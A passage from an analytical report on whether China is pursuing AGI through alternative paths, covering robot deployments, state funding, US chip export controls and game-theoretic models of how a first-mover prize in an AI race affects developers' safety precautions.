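The larger promise of a single system covering the whole city has been harder to keep. In October 2026, ten years after Hangzhou began its city brain, Wang Yang, a scholar at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, wrote in *探索城市社会治理的数字化创新路径* that cities still need to break down the data barriers between departments such as health, social security and the police, and to stop officials from passing problems to one another. The essay is about cities in general and doesn't assess any particular city brain. But a simulator that needs data on "individuals, groups, and public services" would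 run into the same barriers, and better AI won't make departments share their data.

### Robots in a factory and on a road

In March 2025, a team of humanoid robots from the Chinese company UBTech lifted boxes, assembled car parts and checked quality at a factory of the electric-car maker Zeekr. The Carnegie Endowment calls them the first publicly known group of humanoids to handle a wide range of tasks together in a real industrial setting. UBTech later introduced the Walker S2, which changes its own batteries and so could in principle work around the clock.

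The Zeekr trial tests whether robots can coordinate and do useful work in a factory. A factory is easier than a home in that the parts are the same every day and arrive in predictable places. Judging the robots as workers would require knowing how many parts they finished per hour, how many they got wrong and how often a person had to step in. Their reasoning software is based on DeepSeek's R1, so they are another case of embodied AI that depends on a language model. Carnegie puts the Walker S2 at the lower end of embodied AI, among systems with a limited range of tasks, and notes that many humanoids do little more than sit at a reception desk and wave.

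The Beijing half marathon on 19 April 2026 tested robots' endurance. A robot called Lightning finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 25 kilometres an hour and beating the human record of about 57 minutes. The 2025 winner took more than two and a half hours. People's Daily Online's *Embodied AI makes quantum leap in China* (2026) reports that more than 100 teams entered, five times as many as the year before, and that nearly 40 per cent of the robots navigated autonomously. In 2025, almost all were under constant remote control, with engineers jogging beside them.

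The winning time mostly measures motors, joints, batteries and balance. The 40 per cent of robots that steered themselves are more relevant to AI, because they had to see the road and react to it on a course with tight turns, obstacles and slopes of up to 8 per cent. Following a road is a narrow skill that self-driving cars have had for years, and the other 60 per cent of the robots still needed help with it. The race did not include tasks such as opening a door. Yan Weixin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University regards the race as proof of reliability, unlike a stage show that a robot can rehearse. Yan attributes the improvement to many technologies advancing together rather than to a single breakthrough.

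The race also served local business. Beijing E-Town, the development zone where it took place, has a new robot factory whose operator hopes to make 500,000 machines a year by 2030. Stokols visited the same zone to study self-driving cars that communicate with sensors at road junctions, an expensive system of doubtful benefit. A former Baidu planner described it as a political arrangement in which the district bought Baidu's software and computing equipment to subsidise the company and attract carmakers.

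### Demand, data and general ability

Deployment is good evidence of demand for a technology, but not always evidence that it works. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, nearly 85 per cent of the world total, according to figures cited by People's Daily Online. Those figures don't measure how the robots are used. Ding Han of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says humanoids "are not yet ready for widespread application". Subsidies also make demand harder to judge. Optics Valley pays up to half the cost of renting computing power for AI and gives as much as 3 million yuan to model projects, which may be why some of its customers are there.

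Deployment also produces data, which is the stronger part of the argument that it could lead to AGI. But most of the data cover the task the robot already does, so ten thousand hours of lifting boxes at Zeekr may teach it nothing about cooking or caring for a patient.

A test of general ability would have to put the system in an unfamiliar situation. Zeekr's robots could work in a furniture factory with only the instructions a new employee gets. PKU-Wuhan could publish the simulator's forecasts before a new metro line opens, then check whether they matched the actual crowds better than a simple estimate based on existing lines.

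Zhu's team could also test the simulator on a second city. Zhu says they chose Optics Valley for its "ideal balance of scale, complexity, and readiness", and *Science* describes a zone with advanced infrastructure and a "highly supportive local government". Those advantages make it a sensible place to start, but they also make it a poor guide to the rest of China. Most Chinese cities have fewer computers and research institutes, and their officials are less interested in AGI. If agents trained on Optics Valley could predict how people behave in a poor county town in Gansu, that would be some evidence that the approach is general and that the country could use it.

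## Where the money and computing power go

A government that wanted to reach AGI first by an unusual route would have to pay for it, so its spending is a better guide to its priorities than its slogans. The spending figures are best for language models and robots and worst for brain-inspired AI and Zhu's agents, where a hidden strategy would be hardest to spot.

### State money for the alternative paths

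Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly what China spends. Based on the number of funding items he had seen in government documents, he estimated that alternative paths may get 30 to 40 per cent of the state's spending on AGI. Counting items is a good way to estimate spending only if the items are about the same size.

NSFC, China's main science foundation, planned about 15 grants of 400,000 yuan, six of 3 million and three of 8 to 12 million in its call for proposals, *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). The total is about 48 to 60 million yuan ($7 million to $9 million) over three to four years.

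Applicants for the six middle grants could choose from nine topics. Three of these belong to alternative paths: brain-inspired AI, humanlike learning for embodied agents, and the simulated environments that Hannas and colleagues link to Wuhan. That is 33 per cent of the topics, well within Hannas's range. But if each of the three won one grant, together they would get 9 million yuan, or 15 to 19 per cent of the call's funding. A single grant for a new large-model architecture could be worth more than that. Other calls may give the alternatives a larger share, but this one shows that a count of topics can overstate their funding.

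Even the large-model grant is small by industry standards. The winner must train a model with at least 7 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 4 × 10²² operations. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, the American company xAI used about 12,000 times as many to train Grok 4. Grants of this size can pay for developing an idea, but not for testing whether it still works at scale.

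Older totals are no more helpful. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, identified $138 million of Chinese civilian spending on AI research in 2018 that might be comparable with US figures, but considered only the science foundation's part credible enough for a proper comparison. ChinaTalk's Skeptic gives no source or period for the $300 million attributed to the earlier national AI project. A national programme for "new-generation" AI still invites applications, as the Shanghai government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) and NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) show, but neither notice gives a budget.

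None of these figures shows how much BIGAI, BAAI, CASIA or the military spends. Without the institutes' budgets, an outsider can't tell whether Zhu's agents cost the state ten million dollars a year or several hundred million.

The state also has much larger pools of money for investing in companies. Cao describes one of 60 billion yuan in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*. According to Chan, embodied AI is a key target of another, a $138 billion national venture fund. Funds like these suit robot makers, which have products to sell. A laboratory that emulates brains would find it much harder to promise investors a return.

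### The same half-year in dollars

Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in Arab News. The table below compares this with other spending, with all amounts converted to US dollars for half a year at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) implies this exchange rate and is the source of the second row. The third row uses estimates by the investment bank Jefferies, from 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

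| Money | Basis | Billion dollars per half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | half of the upper figure planned for 2026 | 362 |
| Chinese AI infrastructure | half of the 2026 forecast | 70 |
| Capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | first half of 2026 | 28 |
| Bank of China's AI programme | average over five years | 15 |
| Funding of Chinese embodied AI companies | first half of 2026 | 14 |
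| The science foundation's 2025 call | average over the grants | 0.001 |

The rows overlap and measure different things. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have already spent their $28 billion, partly on ordinary cloud services and running chatbots, while a robot company may spend the money it raised this spring over several years. Bank of China's trillion yuan is meant for everything from chips to biomanufacturing. But these details don't explain such large differences. Embodied AI attracted half as much money as three of China's largest technology companies invested, so it is a major industry. The science foundation's funding call is about one fourteen-thousandth of the embodied AI figure.

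The Chinese total may be too low, because Rhodium surveyed 13 listed firms and ByteDance isn't listed. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the title uses Singapore dollars) reports that the company is discussing spending up to US$70 billion in 2026. If Rhodium left ByteDance out, adding it would raise China's spending from 19 to about 29 per cent of what the four American companies plan to spend.

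Forecasts in this field also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 Luong cited an estimate that Chinese spending would stay flat that year, but six months later Rhodium expected it to double.

Chinese companies may run short of money before they run short of chips. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI financing gap* that revenue from the 13 firms' AI laboratories covers less than 8 per cent of this year's investment. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks financing will "probably" matter more than chips in the long run. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." According to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback*, Tencent spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its free cash flow for the quarter was negative 69 billion yuan. China would therefore have a reason to look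 for a cheaper path to AGI even if the United States lifted every export control.

### What the chip controls reach

The US Commerce Department tightened its October 2022 export controls a year later, according to its export bureau, BIS, but Chinese companies could still rent the best chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Linked data centres count as one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at about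 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Some operators that already provide such access have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

By a rough calculation, the rule is a serious obstacle to training a new flagship language model but would barely affect brain-inspired research at its present scale. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 750 H100s would take about 19 months to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which needed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by Luong's figures. Grok 4 would take 53 years. CASIA's SpikingBrain2.0, which took about 4,700 hours of GPU time, would take just over six hours on 750 chips as fast as those originally used.

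People familiar with Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, told Reuters that the company's usual six-month gap between major releases could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, may be delayed until 2027.

Export controls can still hurt the alternative research paths indirectly. SpikingBrain, LingBot-VLA and RynnBrain all started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Alibaba is among the developers that rely more heavily on Nvidia chips overseas. If Qwen falls behind, the systems that other laboratories build from it will too.

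The chip shortage affects robotics too. Chinese robot companies told Reuters that they lack advanced Nvidia chips, and Zhu Mingxuan, who develops robot AI at JoyIn Technology, expects the shortage to become a serious problem as robots improve. The best counterargument comes from Luong, who argues that American controls restrict the training of frontier models but can't stop Chinese factories from collecting data as robots work in them, and that cheap open models reduce the computing needed to use those data. But robot companies still need some chips to train on their data.

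Beijing has chosen to make the shortage somewhat worse. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chipmakers. In a state race, Chan would expect a rush for Nvidia's chips. The limits instead suggest that Beijing is planning for a longer contest. Domestic chips already made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether they can sustain long training runs.

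### Which came first

If China turned to alternative paths because it couldn't get chips, the programmes should have begun after October 2022. Many began well before.

| Programme or policy | Date | First chip controls (October 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Research linking neuroscience and AI | by 1999 | before |
| Brain science and cognition as a priority in a national science plan | 2006 | before |
| China Brain Project | 2016 | before |
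| BIGAI | 2020 | before |
| Peking University's Wuhan institute | November 2022 | one month after |
| City of Beijing's support for "new paths" | May 2023 | after |
| Embodied AI in the Government Work Report | March 2025 | after |
| SpikingBrain | 2025 | after |

By September 2020 there was enough brain-related work in China to fill a whole report, *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020). The Washington Times reports that two American brothers with a brain-inspired image program say a Chinese official verbally offered them $30 million for a fifth of their company in 2018, on condition that it move to China. The brothers are the only source for this offer.

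BIGAI is a less clear case than its date suggests. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer, so by 2020 Chinese planners had some reason to worry about chips, which they did not have in 1999, 2006 or 2016.

Scarce computing power might still explain why the alternative research paths grew so fast after 2022, but the timing can't confirm it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the US chip export controls, and made investors and officials everywhere more interested in all kinds of AI. A programme that expanded in 2023 could have been responding to either event.

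Comparing companies is a better way to test whether scarcity pushes developers toward other paths. If it does, those with the least secure supply should move furthest. Moonshot is especially exposed to the new rule because it rents its computing power, mostly abroad. It has responded by looking for chips to rent in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. This suggests that language-model companies that lose their chips first try to replace them rather than change research path.

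### What the companies are doing

In July 2026, Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in an internal letter that the company would concentrate on AGI research instead of short-term commercial work. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's four priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and "extreme safety governance". The plan is a real attempt by a Chinese company to build AGI, but it stays on the language-model path. None of the four priorities needs a spiking chip or a robot. The self-training priority sounds like the recursive self-improvement that American laboratories talk about.

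Zhipu may have trouble paying for it. By November, shares in Zhipu and its rival MiniMax had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier highs.

Several language-model companies are also hiring for robotics, Global Times reported in December 2026. DeepSeek describes the ability to understand and change the physical world as a key step toward AGI in a job advertisement. MiniMax is looking for an engineer to work on a robot's "brain", and Moonshot has a small team that includes researchers who work on robots part-time. Job advertisements are weak evidence of investment, and nobody has reported how much of their computing power these companies give to robots. According to one analyst quoted in the article, the companies have a commercial motive because chatbot traffic has levelled off and robots would use many tokens. The hiring suggests that these companies see a body as an addition to the language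 model, much as Huang Tiejun and Andrew Yao do.

China's best language models remain close behind the American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each model whose parameters anyone can download and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a set of benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. Epoch AI, a research group, finds on its own index that the lag has averaged four months since January. Both compare models that the public can use, and laboratories may have had better ones in private for some time.

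The gap may soon widen. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months, and Chan also told VOA that he expects the gap to grow in the near term. One reason is the new chip rule. Another is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 came from changes to the architecture, and Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress.

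Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can bring a developer close to the leader, but it works only while another developer is ahead. A company that depends on it is therefore following a fast-follower strategy, regardless of what its founder says about AGI.

### Several races, or several paths

Chan thinks Chinese companies are mostly pursuing different goals from American ones: efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting more out of each chip, using much the same techniques as SpikingBrain. Adoption means giving models away so that developers around the world build on them. Physical integration means putting AI into phones, cars, delivery vehicles and robots. Chan attributes this to the shortage of chips and capital and to Beijing's policies. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu, who talk about AGI, are exceptions Chan names.

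Hannas and Chang of CSET argue that China's deployment of AI and its pursuit of AGI are one programme. They were replying to Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who had praised China for applying AI while America pursued AGI. They want the United States to follow several paths to AGI as well, and to pay for them with national resources.

The largest sums fit both accounts, so they can't show which is right. Chan treats the 93.5 billion yuan for embodied AI as physical integration, while CSET treats it as a path to AGI. SpikingBrain also fits both, because it is a brain-inspired project that makes language models cheaper to run. The Jamestown Foundation, which thinks Beijing is fusing the two goals, could cite nearly all of this spending as support.

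Brain-inspired AI and Zhu's agents would be a better test of Chan's view. Neither has yielded much to sell yet, so heavy state spending on them would be hard to explain as industrial policy. The visible grants are tiny, which supports Chan, but the institutes' budgets, which could prove Chan wrong, are missing.

### What a coordinated bid would look like

China's chip programme shows how the state acts when it gives a goal high priority. Chan calls the programme "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and a state fund raised $47 billion for the industry in its third round. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures", and the government has restricted imports that Chinese AI companies wanted. Some of the work was secret, but Reuters learned of a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine in a Shenzhen laboratory.

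A push for AGI along several paths would begin with many small grants, because nobody knows which path will work. At that stage it would look just like ordinary science funding. Later, an agency with a plan to be first would test the paths against one another, close the weak ones, and move their money, staff and chips to the strongest. Grants would become fewer and much larger from one year to the next, and would go to the same few institutes. If the brain-inspired path won, the state might reserve scarce capacity in its best chip factories for neuromorphic chips, leaving less for Huawei's AI processors. That would be very strong evidence of such a plan, because China badly needs those processors.

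No such shift is visible so far. The science foundation's largest grants in the 2025 call went up to 12 million yuan, and their topics were large models, structural materials and an operating system. Most of the money for embodied AI has gone to companies with robots or robot software to sell. Regulators worried about inflated valuations and overcrowding have made it harder for robot companies to list their shares. If private investors lose interest, the state will have to decide which companies to rescue. It would be much better evidence for CSET's view if the state paid for years of work on general-purpose AI for robots that no customer has ordered than if it rescued companies that supply factories, which would be industrial policy.

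## Formal models of a race with a first-mover prize

China's visible spending doesn't look like a bid to reach AGI first, but many people in Washington believe China is making one, and that belief can do harm even if it is wrong. Economists and political scientists have modeled how a prize for arriving first affects the care developers take. Their models help to work out how a race would affect safety and which conditions would make it more dangerous, but not whether China is racing.

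### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

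A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The spread μ determines how tempting it is to skip precautions. A team that skips all of them gains one point. That point outweighs any difference in capability when μ is well below 1, but when μ is large, the more capable team usually wins anyway.

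Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then face the same choice, pick the same *s*, and win with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, three things follow:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The better chance of winning is therefore worth ε · *se*/μ.
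- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and that victory is now riskier by ε. This costs ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams and μ and *e* both equal to 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both one half. Each team's expected payoff is a quarter, half of what it would get if both took every precaution.

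If a new research path widens the spread to 1.5, safety rises to three quarters and the risk falls to a quarter. If the path also attracts a third team, the risk rises back to one half.

An alternative path to AGI could widen the spread if teams on different paths were likely to end up far apart in capability, and it could add a team if it let in one that couldn't afford to scale language models. If Beijing runs its institutes as one team, as Hannas and Chang suspect, the race has fewer competitors, which would make it safer unless coordination also increased enmity. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity (*e*) removes the risk entirely.

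Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real laboratories, so these percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The directions of the effects are more useful. Based on them, Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward paths where taking risks brings little advantage.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', its safety level is *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. The weakest teams therefore take the most risk. With two teams and μ and *e* both equal to 1, the winner's capability averages two thirds and its safety level averages one third, so the chance of disaster is two thirds.

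If every team has full information, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ, the second team would have to reduce its own safety below *s* − Δ, so it would get less than *s* − Δ on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and if the top teams are tied, the leader takes no precautions.

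The table gives the chance of disaster at full enmity, worked out from these formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Three teams, μ = 1.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |

In every row, the race is safest when laboratories don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption of ignorance by pointing out that AI developers know their resources but not how hard AI is or which routes lead to it. This describes the alternative paths well, since nobody can say whether Zhu's agents are closer to AGI than a language model is or will never lead there. In this model, a race along several unproven paths is safer than one along a single path that everybody understands.

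### Luck, waiting and restraint

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A team with net performance *k* beats a rival with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

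More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot, and rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. This reduces the danger by more than rivals who learn that they are close increase it.

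The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending enormous sums to build a bomb quickly. A race along an alternative path to AGI could change in the same way, becoming dangerous after someone showed that the path worked. If Yao Shunyu is right that Chinese teams quickly copy whatever has been proved possible, the rivals would then be close together and know it, with little uncertainty left to restrain them.

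*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds timing to the model by letting each state deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. The state that is behind, the laggard, waits if it is weak or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. A capable and very hostile laggard deploys despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This complicates American policy, because chip controls that keep China a few months behind could produce such a laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result.

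In some newer models, rivals restrain themselves under certain conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. If that rate is half their top speed, firms that race for a year from a safe start end up six months of full-speed work beyond what is safe, and would have to pause for a year to let safety research catch up. The firms race if the hazard is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

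Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information is a danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but there the teams choose once and can't react, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let each firm watch the other and respond. Governments can react too, so the newer model is probably the better guide to a long contest, though Fudenberg and Koh wrote it about firms and say only that it might apply to the United States and China.

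How high the risk must be to make caution the better choice depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be. In the game behind the 2026 experiment, a player who cuts corners against a careful rival can expect 121.6 points if nothing goes wrong, while two careful players get 59 each. A disaster only wipes out the points, so cutting corners against a careful rival gives the higher expected score until the chance of disaster exceeds 51.5 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which can be much worse than losing.

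In a simplified version of that game, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses will almost certainly win unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance of happening. It therefore expects 0.85 minus 0.15 times the loss from a catastrophe. It gains by breaking the pause only if that loss is less than about 2.3 times the value of winning. If the loser still gets 0.3 from the spread of the technology, the threshold drops to about 1.3.

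Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could serve each state's interest, and that this is becoming more likely as people take the danger more seriously. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. The paper's evidence for changing opinion includes open letters and polls of Americans, which reveal little about how the Politburo rates the danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competitors deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so, because they expect coming second to be worse. The region disappears if the winner has to share enough of the prize.

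Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the prize adds to the speed and danger of a race. In the model, three laboratories race to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months, compared with 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and about 4 per cent under the rule. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions borrowed from a scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the numbers themselves. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three.

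Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its research at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. China's open models are a step in that direction, but a downloadable model doesn't reveal everything its developer learned in making it, and it usually comes out after a delay.

### What a lead is worth

All these models assume a prize, but whether one exists depends first on how much better the leader's AI would be. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. The first row below is roughly the recent gap between China's best open models and the best public American ones, and the second is the largest recent estimate of what that gap may become.

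| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 512 times |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every twelve. At those rates a three-month lead is hardly decisive, but it could be enormous if doubling took only a month. That pace would probably require AI to do most of the research.

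Steady doubling doesn't support the stronger claim, from Hannas and colleagues, that the leader's advantage would keep growing. If both sides double at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. It grows only if more capable AI also improves faster. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. A leader three months ahead of a rival on the same schedule has an advantage of 1.25 to 1 after its first doubling, 2 to 1 after the third and 5 to 1 after the fifth. Gan's scenario has a similar shape. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, so a laboratory three months behind is only halfway when the leader finishes.

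So a first-mover strategy makes sense mainly for those who expect this kind of acceleration. The closed loop that many Chinese researchers favour is less likely to produce it, because robots can learn only as fast as they can act in the physical world.

The length of the lead also depends on how quickly a rival can copy the work. Lawfare calls AI knowledge "leaky" and argues that racing ahead often speeds competitors up. A rival could reproduce a published algorithm for a spiking network within months, but would need much longer to build a new kind of chip or a fleet of robots with years of recorded experience. A Chinese lead in AGI gained by an unusual route would therefore last longest if it depended on factories and data rather than on an idea.

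### Decisive advantage or diffusion

A competitor several times more capable than its rivals may still be unable to dictate terms to them. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead big enough to give its holder complete control of the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the American case for racing rests on several unstated premises. The first is that AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

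People who accept that premise have reason to race, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it also makes racing self-defeating. If AI is expected to give one state a decisive military advantage, rivals have the strongest possible motive to stop that state, by war if necessary. Racing also raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and winning would concentrate power and threaten liberal democracy at home. By this argument, a state that puts survival first shouldn't race. The argument is less persuasive to a leader who thinks the rival will race regardless.

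Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the best-known advocate of a different theory, in which national power comes from the diffusion of technology. General-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance between countries over decades, as engineers and firms throughout an economy learn to use them. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing further and pulled ahead.

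Graylin makes a related case about AI today in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the race has no finish line, that the top models constantly change places, and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Certifying an AI model for classified American systems can take more than 12 months. If the American lead over China is about three months, China would have an equally good model long before the American armed forces could use theirs.

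Graylin also compares the race to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Graylin says America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares. The comparison fails because building superintelligence doesn't require two countries, and the fear is that one could do it alone.

The best reply to the diffusion theory is that AGI might not need decades to spread. New technologies spread slowly largely because people have to learn to use them and redesign their work, and an AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks could do much of this redesign itself. Building power stations and gaining the trust of government ministries would still take time, though, and nobody knows whether that delay would be longer than the first developer's lead over its rivals.

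If diffusion decides the outcome, China can do well without being first, and its adoption targets are the better strategy. China is badly placed on its present path if the outcome depends on being first. Chan told Congress that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and AGI. A Chinese leader who accepted that would have a reason to look for a path that needs less computing power. This is the most coherent motive for the strategy CSET describes. It requires leaders to believe in both a first-mover prize and the alternative path, and there is little evidence that China's leaders believe in either.

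### A race that only one side is running

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has worried about the language of racing since at least 2017, when he and Stephen Cave wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. He argues that China isn't trying to win a race to AGI and that it is dangerous to believe it is. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent and see current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step toward it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, quotes his phrase "dangerous fiction" and his fear that the belief could become self-fulfilling.

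The claim that China is racing to build AGI may be false, but it has been useful to some people. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the harm from racing an imaginary rival. If the United States were a single team facing one such rival, with μ and *e* at 1, it would choose a safety level of one half and needlessly accept a 50 per cent risk. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also says that American companies are racing one another. With three American teams and an imaginary Chinese one, the risk is 75 per cent, and removing the imaginary team reduces it only to 67 per cent. The larger harm may come through regulation, because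 companies cite China when they argue against rules, and in Gan's model the outcome depends on whether a rule binds everyone.

A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead has led to an arms build-up before. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Zhu's talk of AGI as an "atomic bomb" could have a similar effect on American readers, whatever he meant by it.

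For the belief to be self-fulfilling, China would also have to respond by racing. So far there are only hints of how this might happen. In July 2025 a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the first line of America's new AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one remark, but the mechanism is plausible, because officials who want caution are less persuasive when a rival says it is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI.

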